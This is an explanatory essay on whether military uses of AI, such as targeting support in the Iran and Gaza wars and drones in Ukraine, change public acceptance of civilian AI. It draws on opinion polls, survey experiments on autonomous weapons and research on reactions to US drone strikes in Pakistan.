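# How military use of autonomous systems affects the legitimacy and acceptance of AI

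## What do legitimacy and acceptance of AI mean, and how could war affect them?

Military AI is any AI system built for or used by armed forces. It includes software that plans fuel deliveries and sorts satellite photographs as well as software that steers weapons. Armed forces have used such systems in Ukraine, Gaza and Iran. It is an open question whether this fighting changes what people think of civilian AI, such as tools that write letters, read medical scans and screen job applicants. Such a change would be a spillover, in which events involving one thing alter attitudes to another. Almost nobody has measured this spillover directly, so most of the evidence comes from related subjects, such as opinion polls on weapons, research on drone campaigns and the history of older technologies with both military and civilian uses.

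### Legitimacy, acceptance and trust

Legitimacy is the belief that a technology, or the people who use and govern it, has a right to its role. Acceptance is willingness to use a technology or tolerate others using it, whether or not one thinks it is legitimate. Trust is the expectation that a system, or the organization running it, will perform well and do no harm.

Suppose a bank lets an AI system decide who gets a mortgage. An applicant may deny the system's legitimacy because she feels a machine should not decide where her family lives. She may still accept the system and apply, because every other bank in town works the same way. She may even trust the software, expecting it to judge her finances more accurately than a tired clerk would, whether or not she trusts the bank.

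War could change one of these attitudes without changing the others. People might trust image recognition less after learning that a targeting system had mistaken a bus for a missile launcher. A strike that accurately hit the wrong people might damage legitimacy without lowering that trust. In either case, people may keep using chatbots because their employers expect it, so usage figures are a poor guide to legitimacy.

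A person who opposes a strike may object to the weapon, the state that fires it or the technology inside it. Someone who detests the American bombing of Iran may have no complaint about AI. In the research literature, blowback is the claim that strikes create more hostility or violence against the attacker than they remove, so it concerns the state. Technological stigma concerns the technology. It is a lasting mark of danger or wrongdoing that makes people avoid a technology whatever its measured risk.

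### Piloted drones, decision support and autonomous weapons

The word "drone" covers uncrewed machines that differ widely in how much a person controls them. A person flies a remotely piloted drone, watches its camera feed and decides when to strike. The American drones that struck Pakistan and Yemen in the 2000s and 2010s were remotely piloted, and such aircraft may contain no AI. An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. Many current drones fall between the two, with a pilot who picks the target and software that steers the final approach.

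A decision-support system is software that proposes targets or courses of action for a person to approve or reject. It need not be part of a weapon. The approval is supposed to keep the decision human, but a person can approve a proposal without really judging it. This is why there are demands for meaningful human control, which requires that a person understand a use of force, be able to stop it and answer for it. Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026) point out in *Beyond Killer Robots* that a formal place "in the loop" is not enough if the person cannot follow what the system is doing or step in when it goes wrong. The particular worry with decision support is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without checking it. Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, quotes Nilza Amaral of the think tank Chatham House, who fears that approval of targets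 could become "a mere formality". A decision-support system would then work much like an autonomous weapon, even though a person still approved each target.

### Ukraine, Gaza and Iran

In Ukraine both armies jam radio signals, which can cut a drone off from its pilot. One solution is to connect the drone to its pilot by fibre-optic cable, which leaves no signal to jam. Vivdych (2026), in *20% to 70%*, reported that these human-piloted drones now make up 70% of those that Ukraine's National Guard uses, up from about a fifth. Another solution is to put AI on board. The Ukrainian news agency УНН, in *Без GPS і постійного зв’язку* ("Without GPS and constant communication"), described software that helps drones navigate, recognise targets and correct their course under jamming, but cannot yet fully replace the operator. There is less evidence of full autonomy. Kryzhanivska (2026), in *Ukraine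 Drone Brief*, reported that Russian drones with autonomous guidance struck Kyiv on 2 December 2026, and that some Russian designs can find, select and strike targets without an operator. This does not show how often crews let them do so. Ukrainian drone companies told Livingstone (2026), in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push*, that they always leave the final decision to strike to a person.

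The best-known systems used in Gaza are decision-support software. The Israeli military confirmed in 2023 that it used a system named Habsora ("the Gospel") to produce targets quickly. Much of the public reporting since then relies on unnamed sources. In April 2024, the journalist Yuval Abraham cited six Israeli intelligence officers in +972 Magazine who described a second system, Lavender. They said it had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants, and that officers sometimes spent about 20 seconds on a name before approving a strike. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants and described its software as tools that help analysts cross-check intelligence.

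The United States and Israel began their air campaign against Iran on 28 February 2026, and American officials have said on the record that AI helped to choose the targets, in statements gathered by Klare. Palantir's Maven Smart System combines radar signals, satellite and drone images and electronic communications into one picture of the battlefield. It also suggests which unit should strike a target, and how. The White House counted more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days. The role of Claude, Anthropic's language model, is less certain. The New York Times (2026) reported that Claude does not directly create targets but works with Maven to identify points of interest for intelligence officers. The technology site The Decoder credited it with suggesting roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. The two accounts conflict, and Anthropic's chief executive said in June that he did not know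 what role Claude had played in the war's most notorious strike, on a school (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic CEO doesn't know if Claude hit Iran school*).

### From a strike to a change of attitude

A strike abroad can change how people treat AI at home only through several steps, any of which can fail. People have to hear of the strike, attribute the harm at least partly to AI rather than entirely to commanders or the state, apply that judgement to other AI, and then change what they use or support.

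Hearing of a strike is the easiest of these, though people must also learn that AI was involved. Attribution is much harder, as the school strike illustrates. On the first day of the Iran war, a Tomahawk missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern city of Minab. O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, puts the dead at 156 civilians, 120 of them children, while Iranian officials reported at least 175 deaths. President Trump at one point blamed Iran. Critics blamed AI, and Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, described an "immediate rush" to do so. By 11 March, officials were telling The New York Times that the military had relied on outdated data, which still labelled the school as a military target, and that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error. Albergotti argued that AI would probably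 have caught the mistake, since even an internet search could have found the school.

By the autumn, AI was again suspected of contributing to the Minab strike. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) summarises an investigation by Bloomberg, whose sources had taken part in the Pentagon's internal review. They said that Maven had included the site among its recommended targets and that some staff had trusted those recommendations too much. This is consistent with the explanation about old data, because a system can turn an outdated record into a recommendation and a hurried reviewer can miss the error. In late November, according to O'Connor, the Pentagon had still not released its findings.

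A fact-finding mission of the UN Human Rights Council gave yet another account of who was responsible. According to Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* (2026), it found "reasonable grounds" to believe that the United States had committed a war crime at Minab, a finding the White House rejected. A newspaper reader who followed these accounts could reasonably have blamed the database, the officers, the software or the American government, but only blaming the software would change the reader's view of AI.

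Generalising from military to civilian AI is easier when both use the same product. Four days into the war, Olson (2026) opened her column *Claude AI Helped Bomb Iran. But How Exactly?* by observing that a model which helps people draft a marketing email or find a recipe had also helped to attack Iran. The column doesn't show whether readers would have made this connection themselves, or minded it. Generalising from Maven to a hospital's scan-reading software is a bigger leap. There is some reason to think people might make it, because researchers have found that people generalise one algorithm's failure to other algorithms more than one person's failure to other people. Researchers call this algorithmic transference.

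A person who thinks worse of all AI may still keep using it. Albergotti gives driverless cars as a case where single incidents did have consequences: one accident led Uber to shut its self-driving programme, and another ended the San Francisco robotaxi service of Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. But those accidents happened on civilian roads and involved the same product that the companies then withdrew. To have a lasting effect, a wartime event would probably have to enter collective memory, the shared account of its past that a group maintains through families, schools, media and ceremonies.

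The share of people affected can shrink quickly at each step of the chain. In an invented example, if 80% of a population heard of a strike and of AI's part in it, half of those blamed the AI, 30% of those extended the blame to other AI, and a third of those changed what they use or support, that last group would be about 4% of the population (0.8 × 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.33). A small overall effect could therefore hide a strong reaction in a few people, and a heated public argument about a strike could barely change civilian use of AI.

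### Rival possibilities

The simplest rival hypothesis is that war has no effect on acceptance of civilian AI, because people see missiles and chatbots as separate things.

War could also raise AI's standing, if people credit AI with protecting them. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of public attitudes to AI, describes a 2015 American survey in which 61% of respondents supported autonomous weapons when the question presented them as protecting US soldiers and as more effective than the alternatives, compared with 41% when it presented them as offensive and no more effective. Successful defence might also increase support for real systems, most likely in a country under attack. But the respondents were judging weapons, so the survey did not test whether support for civilian AI would rise too.

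Experience with everyday AI may also shape views of military AI. Most people know AI from their phones and workplaces and have never seen a targeting system, so they may judge military AI by the AI they know. Jungherr and colleagues surveyed 9,000 people in nine countries in January 2026 and found that belief in AI's benefits to society was the strongest predictor of support for its military uses. On scales from 1 to 7, each additional point of belief in the benefits was associated with 0.45 points more support, with other attitudes, age, gender and education held constant. Everyday AI may be shaping views of military AI, but the result is equally consistent with approval of military AI making people more hopeful about AI in general, or with enthusiasm for new technology driving both. Because the survey measured both attitudes at the same time, it cannot show which came first. The interviews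 also took place before the Iran war began.

### What a survey experiment adds

An ordinary poll about autonomous weapons also can't show whether military use changes attitudes to civilian AI. People who reject the weapons may welcome AI in hospitals, or may have disliked all AI for years. To find this spillover, a researcher has to measure attitudes to civilian AI and compare people who differ only in what they know about military AI.

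A survey experiment does this by giving respondents different information at random. The 2015 American survey was one, with the description of the weapon as the part that varied. To test for spillover, a researcher could show one group a news story about a deadly strike on targets that AI had proposed, and a second group the same story with human analysts in place of the AI. A third group would read about something unrelated. All three would then answer the same question, such as whether they would let an AI system read their medical scan. Because chance alone decides who reads what, the groups should otherwise be alike on average, and the effect is the difference between their answers:

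effect of AI's involvement = share who agree after the AI story − share who agree after the human-analyst story

If 52% agreed after reading about AI and 60% after reading about human analysts, the estimated spillover would be a loss of eight percentage points. With 500 people in each group, chance alone seldom produces a gap of more than about six points. News of any deadly strike may worsen people's mood, so comparing the human-analyst group with the third group shows how much of the change comes from the violence itself.

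The method also has weaknesses. Reading one story on a screen is a poor substitute for months of war coverage, and an effect measured a minute later may be gone within a week. Prior knowledge is a bigger problem after 2026. Random assignment puts people who already know about Minab in every group. If the news has already changed their minds, the experiment will find little or no difference between the groups, and the researcher may wrongly conclude that the war had no effect.

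## What do people think of AI in war?

Most research on public attitudes to AI in war is about autonomous weapons, although the software that helped choose targets in Gaza and Iran was decision support. The findings look contradictory. Majorities in most countries oppose autonomous weapons in opinion polls, but in experiments many people accept one when they learn that it would protect soldiers or make fewer mistakes.

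### The Ipsos polls

The market research company Ipsos ran three international polls for the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of non-governmental organisations that wants a treaty to ban autonomous weapons. In January 2017, 56% of respondents in 23 countries opposed the weapons. In December 2018, the figure was 61% in 26 countries, according to Human Rights Watch, which coordinated the campaign. In December 2020, 62% of nearly 19,000 people in 28 countries opposed them, 21% supported them and 17% were unsure.

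Respondents to the 2018 question first read that the United Nations was reviewing the "strategic, legal and moral implications" of these weapons. They then read that the weapons could select and attack targets without human intervention, and how they differed from existing drones, and were asked how they felt about their use in war. The description is accurate, but the mention of a UN review suggests that something may be wrong with the weapons, and the question gives no reason why an army would want them.

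There is only weak evidence for the campaign coordinator's claim, made after the second poll, that public sentiment was "hardening". Ipsos had revised the question slightly since 2017, and opposition rose in only 14 of the 23 countries that took part both times, in some of them by less than the margin of error. The three countries added in 2018 do not explain the overall rise, because opposition there averaged about 61%. In China opposition rose by 24 percentage points, to 60%, in less than two years, so either many respondents there had no settled view or the two samples differed. Overall opposition hardly changed between 2018 and 2020, when Ipsos kept the question the same.

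In 2018, opposition to autonomous weapons ranged from 78% in Turkey to 41% in Israel and 37% in India. Majorities also opposed them in Russia (59%) and the United States (52%), whose governments were resisting a treaty. Human Rights Watch acknowledged that respondents in 10 of the 28 countries in the 2020 poll were richer and more often online than the population as a whole.

Ipsos also asked opponents for their reasons and let them give more than one. In 2020, 66% said that the weapons would "cross a moral line because machines should not be allowed to kill", 53% that they would be unaccountable and 42% that they might suffer technical failures. If the 66% meant their answer literally, most opponents object on principle, and more accurate weapons would do little to change their minds.

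### Can a survey measure the public conscience?

In 2013, the political scientist Charli Carpenter conducted the first detailed American survey on autonomous weapons, asking 1,000 people how they felt about them and letting them explain why in their own words. openDemocracy's *How scared are people of killer robots and why does it matter* reports that 55% opposed the weapons, with nearly 40% strongly opposed. Carpenter's *How Do Americans Feel About Fully Autonomous Weapons* (2013) found even stronger opposition among veterans, military families and serving personnel, and the strongest among active-duty troops, whom the weapons might protect. Supporters mostly hoped to save American lives, and few mentioned foreign civilians, according to the political science site Good Authority.

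Such figures could be used in legal arguments. The Martens Clause, a provision in the treaties on the conduct of war, appeals to the "dictates of the public conscience" where no specific rule exists. Campaigners argued that autonomous weapons offend that conscience and that states should therefore ban them.

Michael Horowitz, another political scientist, ran the 2015 American survey experiment to test how firm the opposition was. A favourable description of the weapons raised support for them. Among respondents who read no such description, 48% opposed the weapons, 38% supported them and 15% were unsure. The respondents were a convenience sample, recruited because they were easy to reach, and not a cross-section of the country. Horowitz concluded that it was too early to say that autonomous weapons violate the public conscience.

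Carpenter objected to Horowitz's experiment in *How Not to Measure the Public Conscience* (2016), a post on the world politics blog Duck of Minerva. Carpenter argued that leading questions can produce almost any answer, and that Horowitz had led people in only one direction. His descriptions did not mention malfunctioning machines, civilian deaths or a greater likelihood of war, all of which people had raised unprompted in 2013. Carpenter also argued that the experiment did not measure conscience, which matters because it restrains people when they have something to gain. Some people will say they approve of torture if they are told in a survey that it works and that a bomb is about to go off, but they may still have a moral objection to it.

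In reply, Horowitz (2016), in *Building social science knowledge on public attitudes and autonomous weapons*, said he had not claimed to measure the public conscience. He wanted to learn how opinion would respond to the arguments that politicians and campaigners were likely to make. Most people know little about autonomous weapons, so their unprompted answers may be first reactions that change as soon as they learn more. He had left out a description of the weapons as worse than the alternatives because Carpenter had already shown that people opposed them without that prompting. He also criticized plain polls for counting a pacifist's opposition to all weapons as opposition to autonomy.

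Carpenter has the stronger argument about conscience, because people who accept a weapon on the assumption that it works have not said whether they believe it works. But the flaw Horowitz identified is serious for anyone who wants to know what people think of AI. To separate dislike of autonomy from dislike of weapons, researchers need to compare two weapons that differ only in autonomy.

### Accidents, responsibility and dignity

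In June 2022, Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka asked 999 American adults to imagine a UN-mandated operation against the Boko Haram insurgency in Nigeria (*Algorithmic Aversion*, 2023). In the scenario, intelligence has located a suspected training camp in a village, and the commander can strike it with either of two drones. A human pilot chooses the target for one drone, while a computer program chooses it for the other with no further human input. Respondents had to say which drone the commander should use.

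The researchers randomly divided participants into five groups. The control group read nothing about accuracy. The second group read that the two drones were equally likely to mistake civilians for insurgents, and the third read the same but was also told that officers would be held responsible for unlawful deaths. The last two groups read that the piloted drone was more likely to make this mistake, by a modest margin in one group and a large margin in the other.

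People strongly preferred that a human choose the target. Only 7% of the control group chose the autonomous drone. A general dislike of weapons cannot explain this preference, since both drones fired a missile at the same village.

The paper reports the effect of the added information as odds ratios. The odds of choosing the autonomous drone are the share who choose it divided by the share who do not, so a share of 7% gives odds of 7 to 93, or about 0.075. An odds ratio is the odds in one group divided by the odds in another.

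| Comparison | Odds ratio | Approximate share choosing the autonomous drone |
|---|---|---|
| Control group | – | 7% |
| Equal risk, compared with control | 2.0 | 13% |
| Piloted drone modestly riskier, compared with equal risk | 10.2 | 61% |
| Piloted drone much riskier, compared with modestly riskier | 1.2 (could be chance) | 66% |

The shares below the first row are approximate because they come from multiplying the odds step by step. Support for the autonomous drone jumped when it was slightly more accurate than the human pilot. A larger advantage made no clear further difference, and about a third of people still chose the human pilot even after reading that the pilot was much more likely to kill civilians.

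Telling people that both drones were equally likely to hit the wrong target doubled the odds that they would prefer the autonomous one, presumably because some had assumed it was less accurate. To check this, the researchers asked another 300 Americans to read the control group's scenario and estimate the risk of hitting the wrong target. The average guess was about 55% for the autonomous drone and 37% for the piloted one. But people who thought the drones equally risky still tended to prefer the piloted one, so beliefs about accuracy don't fully explain the preference.

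Responsibility had less influence than you would expect from the campaign's arguments. Assuring respondents that officers would be held accountable for unlawful deaths did not significantly raise support for the autonomous drone, though a single sentence in a questionnaire may have been too little to reassure them. In a further survey of 1,037 Americans, 57% thought it would be harder to hold someone legally accountable for deaths caused by an autonomous drone, but they were no less likely than others to choose it. They may have doubted that anyone would be held accountable for a piloted strike either.

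To study dignity, Rosendorf and colleagues surveyed 836 of their original respondents again a month later. They asked whether even terrorists deserve dignity, whether only humans should be allowed to kill humans, and whether a machine that carried out executions would violate prisoners' dignity more seriously than existing methods. People with stronger concerns about dignity were less likely to choose the autonomous drone, but many chose it anyway when it was more accurate. The link between concern and choice is a correlation, because the researchers could not assign concern for dignity at random. "Dignity" may be the wrong word for what troubles people. In the survey of 1,037, 71% saw no difference in dignity between the two ways of being killed, although 41% considered death by computer program less ethical.

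All these respondents were American, and their imagined enemy was a terrorist group, against which people might tolerate almost anything. The same researchers, joined by Anja Dahlmann, therefore ran an experiment in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China, reported in *Mind over Metal* (Rosendorf, Smetana and colleagues). It varied the risk of hitting the wrong target and whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state. Information about risk had similar effects in all four countries, and the type of enemy had no significant effect, according to *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons*, a summary that the researchers' institute, the Peace Research Center Prague, published in February 2026. Chinese respondents were more supportive overall. The summary gives no effect sizes, but its findings make it less likely that the American result depended on American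 respondents or on the choice of Boko Haram.

### Six uses of military AI in nine countries

Autonomous weapons are only a small part of military AI, and the survey by Jungherr and colleagues is unusual in asking about a wider range of uses. Ipsos interviewed 1,000 internet users in each of nine countries: China, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States. The interviews ran from 28 January to 2 March 2026, so only the last three days overlapped with the Iran war.

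Respondents rated how appropriate six uses were, from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("completely"). Three involve lethal force and three do not, and the machine's share of the decision increases within each set. The table shows the average ratings in four of the countries.

| Use of AI | UK | Germany | US | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Non-lethal* | | | | |
| Finding supply routes in satellite images | 5.08 | 5.33 | 5.22 | 5.50 |
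| Recommending safe evacuation routes | 4.94 | 5.10 | 5.15 | 5.47 |
| Controlling drones that disrupt enemy communications | 4.71 | 4.91 | 4.99 | 5.52 |
| *Lethal* | | | | |
| Identifying targets for future air strikes | 4.67 | 4.92 | 4.85 | 5.41 |
| Suggesting attack options during combat | 4.45 | 4.80 | 4.83 | 5.40 |
| Detecting and destroying enemy units without human intervention | 3.89 | 4.15 | 4.31 | 4.98 |

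The autonomous lethal system scored lowest in all nine countries, but its average fell below the middle of the scale only in Britain. (The paper at one point gives the midpoint as 3.5, but on a scale from 1 to 7 it is 4.) Target identification, the kind of task that Maven performed in Iran, scored well above the midpoint everywhere. This suggests that, just before the war, the public did not generally object to the kind of AI that would soon be used in it.

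These averages probably overstate support for military AI slightly, because they exclude people who gave no rating at all. Those people tended to see fewer benefits in AI and to object more strongly to machines that kill. Respondents could answer "cannot assess", and in France 28.5% chose that answer for all six uses, compared with 6.6% in China. When the researchers analysed what predicts support, they included these people by estimating their answers.

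For that analysis, the researchers averaged the six ratings into one index of support. They then tested how each of several attitudes, measured on a scale from 1 to 7, related to support with the others held constant. The coefficient *b* is the difference in support that goes with scoring one point higher on an attitude.

| Attitude | All six uses (*b*) | Autonomous lethal system only (*b*) |
|---|---|---|
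| AI benefits society | 0.45 | 0.53 |
| Military force is sometimes right ("hawkishness") | 0.17 | 0.09 |
| AI is risky for society | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| Machines that kill are wrong in principle | −0.01 | −0.13 |

Someone who rated AI's benefits at 7 would thus score about 1.8 points higher on the index than an otherwise similar person who rated them at 3. A four-point difference in hawkishness goes with a difference of about 0.7 points on the index. Principled opposition to machines that kill made practically no difference to the index, partly because half of it concerns uses that don't involve killing. A person can object to killer robots and see no harm in software that finds evacuation routes. In a separate analysis of the autonomous lethal system alone, principled opposition was clearly associated with lower support. The researchers had not planned this analysis, which makes it somewhat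 weaker evidence, but the result is what one would expect if people were answering the questions carefully.

People who thought AI dangerous tended to want more of it in the armed forces, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted. The researchers suggest that these people may see AI as powerful and fear that rivals will get it first, or that those who rate both its risks and its benefits highly may simply regard it as important. Another possible explanation is that some respondents tend to agree with any statement in a survey, and so would give high ratings to the risks, the benefits and the military uses alike.

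Jungherr and colleagues suggest that experience with "smart toasters" may matter more to views of military AI than fear of killer robots. That goes beyond what they measured. Their questions about benefits covered economic growth, government planning, political parties' communication with voters and threats to humanity, but not whether respondents used AI themselves or had found it helpful.

The coefficient of 0.45 also doesn't show which attitude came first. Suppose that Anna uses AI at work, comes to like it and concludes that the army should have it too. Ben admires the drones that defend Ukraine and decides that AI must be good for the economy. Carla trusts her government and approves of whatever it does with AI, from crisis planning to picking targets. All three would rate both AI's benefits and its military uses highly, so their answers would look alike. Controlling for other attitudes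 removes only the influences that the researchers measured. They measured trust in people's own government only in the United States and China, where the major powers that people rated included their own country. Only Ben's case is a spillover from military to civilian AI. Finding people like him would require a survey experiment, or interviews with the same people before and after an event such as the Iran war.

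Attitudes to particular states also had a small influence. In Finland, Germany, Italy and Spain, people who distrusted Russia more were slightly more favourable to military AI. In Britain and the United States, people who trusted the United States more were also slightly more favourable. Only about 5% of the variation in support was between countries, and the rest was between people in the same country.

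### When other countries have the weapons

Support for autonomous weapons can rise when people fear falling behind other countries. In a 2025 Gallup survey with the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank that promotes American technological leadership, 48% of Americans opposed developing AI-enabled autonomous weapons and 39% supported it. When asked to suppose that other countries had developed them first, 53% were in favour and 32% against. Vigers and Lall's *American Views on AI, National Security in 5 Charts* also reports that 87% thought foreign governments were at least somewhat likely to attack the United States with AI within 20 years, so the second scenario probably seemed plausible to most respondents.

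In an experiment for *AI on the Battlefield*, DiGiuseppe, Paula and Rommel (2025) surveyed 2,500 Americans and told some of them that other countries were already developing AI weapons. This increased support for developing the weapons, whether the other countries were rivals or allies. Fear alone does not easily explain the increase after news about allies. Some people may have taken that news as a sign that the weapons were normal. Learning about other countries' development did not reduce support for international cooperation to limit AI on the battlefield. People can want a weapon if other countries have it and still prefer that no country did, so a poll showing support for development is poor evidence of opposition to a treaty.

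### Who gets the blame

*The political viability of AI on the battlefield* (Zwald, Kennedy and Ozer, 2025) reports three experiments on a representative sample of Americans, which varied how much of the work a human or a machine did. The more autonomous the system, the less people blamed its operator for a mistake that killed civilians. They also felt less of the kind of trust that one person places in another, but their trust in the system's reliability hardly changed.

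That last result seems to conflict with the guesses of the 300 Americans, who thought an autonomous drone would be much more likely to hit the wrong target than one operated by a human. The results may differ because those 300 people rated the two drones side by side, which invites a contrast, while someone who reads about a single system has nothing to compare it with. People may have only a vague idea of how accurate any drone is, yet be confident that a human should do better.

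The shift in blame could affect acceptance of civilian AI only if people transferred the blame to the technology itself, but the experiments measured how much people blamed the operator.

### Why the polls and the experiments seem to disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from comparing answers to different questions. Ipsos asked whether people approved of autonomous weapons in war, and respondents could reject them outright. In the Boko Haram scenario, the strike goes ahead either way, and respondents only choose which drone carries it out. Someone who wants a worldwide ban could consistently choose the autonomous drone because it would kill fewer villagers. The 61% figure for those who chose it after reading that it was modestly safer therefore does not measure support for such weapons.

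Respondents in the experiments also have to accept facts that nobody has in real life, such as that the autonomous drone makes fewer mistakes. Ipsos respondents had to guess, and most people seem to guess that the machine is worse. The two groups may hold the same values and differ only in what they believe about the weapon.

People's answers can look inconsistent even within a single survey. Americans surveyed by Jungherr and colleagues strongly agreed that machines should never make life-and-death decisions without human control, with an average of 6.05 out of 7. Yet they rated the autonomous lethal system 4.31 for appropriateness, which is slightly favourable. The survey described it as a "defense system" that destroys "enemy units" on a battlefield, and mentioned no civilians. Many people evidently hold a general rule against machines that kill but relax it for a case that sounds like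 self-defence. An attack on a town would probably have scored lower.

Horowitz and Maxey (2026), in *Morally opposed*, distinguish whether a person's view of autonomous weapons rests on moral conviction from whether it concerns the weapon itself or its results. Researchers often merge the two by treating principled opposition as moral and conditional opposition as merely practical. Someone who believes it is always wrong for a machine to kill has a moral objection to the weapon itself. Someone who opposes the weapon because it would kill more civilians also has a moral objection, but would drop it if the weapon proved safer. In two surveys of Americans, Horowitz and Maxey found that moral conviction was common, but that some attitudes still depended on outcomes, above all on the protection of civilians. On this reading, some of the Ipsos respondents who spoke of a moral line would never accept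 such weapons, while others would if the weapons saved lives.

The third of Americans who kept the human pilot even when that meant more civilian deaths are the best estimate in these studies of the first group's size. The estimate is rough, since some of them may not have believed what they read about the drones. Opinion in the larger group follows the evidence on accuracy, so it could move in either direction. The Boko Haram experiment tested only whether support would rise, because its autonomous drone was never less accurate than the alternative. Support was also only 7% in the control group, so it had little room to fall. Support for decision-support systems started much higher, so it had further to fall after a strike such as the one on the school in Minab.

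## Did drone strikes turn people against the countries that carried them out?

The United States was killing people with drones long before any army used AI to propose targets, so there is far more research on how people reacted to drones. Since 2004 the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) has launched more than 430 drone strikes in Pakistan against al Qaeda and Taliban militants in the Federally Administered Tribal Areas (FATA), then a semi-autonomous region on the Afghan border.

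Most people in most countries disapproved of the strikes, but there is little sign that this made them think worse of the United States. Researchers still disagree about whether the strikes led to more violence in Pakistan.

### Disapproval in 44 countries

In spring 2012 the Pew Research Center asked people in 20 countries whether they approved of American "missile strikes from pilotless aircraft called drones to target extremists" in places such as Pakistan, Yemen and Somalia. Majorities disapproved in 17 of the 20 countries (Zenko, *The World (and Women) Hates U.S. Drone Strikes*). Disapproval reached 90% in Greece and 89% in Egypt (Pew Research Center, 2013), but the British were almost evenly divided and 47% of Indians had no opinion. The United States was the only country where a majority approved (62%).

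Pew repeated the question in 2013 and 2014. At least half of the public disapproved in 31 of 39 countries in 2013, according to Dawn, a Pakistani newspaper, and in 37 of 44 in 2014. That is roughly four countries in five each year, but opposition grew within some countries from 2013 to 2014. It rose by more than 15 percentage points in France, Germany, Senegal and Uganda, and by 11 points in the United States.

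The question probably made the strikes sound better than many people thought they were, because it called the targets "extremists" and did not mention bystanders. It also named the United States, so anyone who disliked American foreign policy could disapprove without having a view on drones.

The 2014 survey also asked people for their overall opinion of the United States. The table shows both sets of answers for seven countries (Pew Research Center, *Global Opposition to U.S. Surveillance and Drones*, 2014).

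| Country | Disapprove of US drone strikes | Favourable opinion of the US |
|---|---|---|
| South Korea | 75% | 82% |
| France | 72% | 75% |
| Germany | 67% | 51% |
| Pakistan | 66% | 14% |
| Turkey | 83% | 19% |
| Egypt | 87% | 10% |
| Jordan | 90% | 12% |

South Koreans and Pakistanis disapproved of American drone strikes to a similar degree but had almost opposite opinions of the United States. In South Korea, 75% of people disapproved of the strikes and 82% viewed the United States favourably, so at least 57% must have done both. In France, at least 47% did. Across the 35 countries that Pew surveyed in both 2013 and 2014, the median favourable rating of the United States was 62% in both years.

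The survey could detect damage to America's reputation, because it detected damage from revelations about American surveillance. In 2013 Edward Snowden, a former National Security Agency contractor, revealed how widely the agency intercepted communications. A year later, people in 22 of 36 countries were significantly less likely to believe that the American government respected its own citizens' freedoms. In Germany, where the agency had listened to the chancellor's phone calls, the share who trusted President Obama to do the right thing in world affairs fell from 88% to 71%. But the drone campaign was ten years old by then, so comparing 2013 with 2014 would miss any harm it had done earlier.

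### What Pakistanis knew about the strikes

For Pew Research Center's *A Less Gloomy Mood in Pakistan* (2014), interviewers spoke to 1,203 adults in person. When asked the same question about American strikes, 66% disapproved, 3% approved and 30% gave no opinion. A year earlier 68% had disapproved and 5% had approved. The interviewers also read out three statements about the strikes:

| The strikes ... | Agree | Disagree | Don't know |
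|---|---|---|---|
| kill too many innocent people | 67% | 9% | 24% |
| are necessary to defend Pakistan from extremist groups | 21% | 46% | 33% |
| take place without the Pakistani government's approval | 41% | 23% | 36% |

Pew did not interview anyone in FATA, for security reasons, and its sample represented about 82% of Pakistani adults. It also interviewed disproportionately many city dwellers, but corrected for this by giving rural answers more weight. Weighting can't make up for leaving out FATA, but even a perfect national sample of this size would have included fewer than 30 FATA residents, because the region had only about 2% of Pakistan's population. A national poll can therefore measure what Pakistanis in general thought of the strikes, but not what people who lived under the drones thought.

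In earlier years, Pew first asked whether people had heard of the strikes. In 2010, only 35% had, and 93% of those called the strikes a bad thing, according to Pew Research Center's *Little Knowledge of Drone Strikes in Pakistan*. In 2012, 55% had heard of them, and 97% of those called them a bad thing, according to Pew's *Little Support in Pakistan for American Drone Strikes Targeting Extremist Leaders*. As a share of everyone interviewed, that is about 33% in 2010 (0.35 × 0.93) and 53% in 2012 (0.55 × 0.97).

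In *You Say Pakistanis All Hate the Drone War?*, Fair, Kaltenthaler and Miller accused critics of the strikes of overlooking this. They analysed individual answers to Pew's 2010 survey and found that people who knew about the strikes were more likely to be male, educated and online. Among those who knew, the better educated were more likely to support the strikes. The researchers attributed this to the media, because the Urdu-language press was fiercely hostile to the strikes while English-language newspapers carried some arguments for them. Sympathy for political Islam made no difference. In 2013 they ran their own survey of 7,656 Pakistanis, and again argued that awareness was limited and that beliefs about the strikes spread by word of mouth.

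They were right that few Pakistanis had an informed opinion in 2010, but their description of the opposition as "a vocal plurality" fits the later polls less well. In 2013 and 2014 Pew put its question to all respondents, and two-thirds disapproved. Some of those who disapproved may have first heard of the strikes from the interviewer, but they still objected to a foreign country firing missiles into Pakistan.

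Most Pakistanis already disliked the United States before the first strike. In 2002, 69% had an unfavourable opinion of it. This rose to 80% in 2012 and fell to 59% in 2014, mostly because the share with no opinion tripled from 9% to 27%. Among those with an opinion, 87% were unfavourable in 2002, 67% in 2006, 87% in 2012 and 81% in 2014.

Pakistani opinion of the United States worsened while drone strikes were frequent, but national polls can't separate the effect of the strikes from that of other events. In 2012, 74% of Pakistanis called the United States an enemy, up from 64% in 2009, according to Pew Research Center's *Pakistani Public Opinion Ever More Critical of U.S.* Between those polls, in 2011, a CIA contractor shot two men dead in Lahore, American commandos killed Osama bin Laden without telling Pakistan's government, the press revealed that the CIA had used a sham vaccination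 drive in its search for him, and American aircraft killed 24 Pakistani soldiers at a border post.

### The dispute over North Waziristan

The blowback claim is about hostility that leads to violence, so it concerns people who might join a militant group more than average opinion. In *Do U.S. Drone Strikes Cause Blowback?*, Shah (2018) argued that the claim rested mainly on anecdotes, unreliable news reports and research by advocacy groups. His interviews and survey data from Pakistan showed "little or no evidence" that strikes had a significant effect on militant recruitment. He found other causes more important, including poverty, political grievances, militants forcing young men to join, and the Pakistani state's repression of local people.

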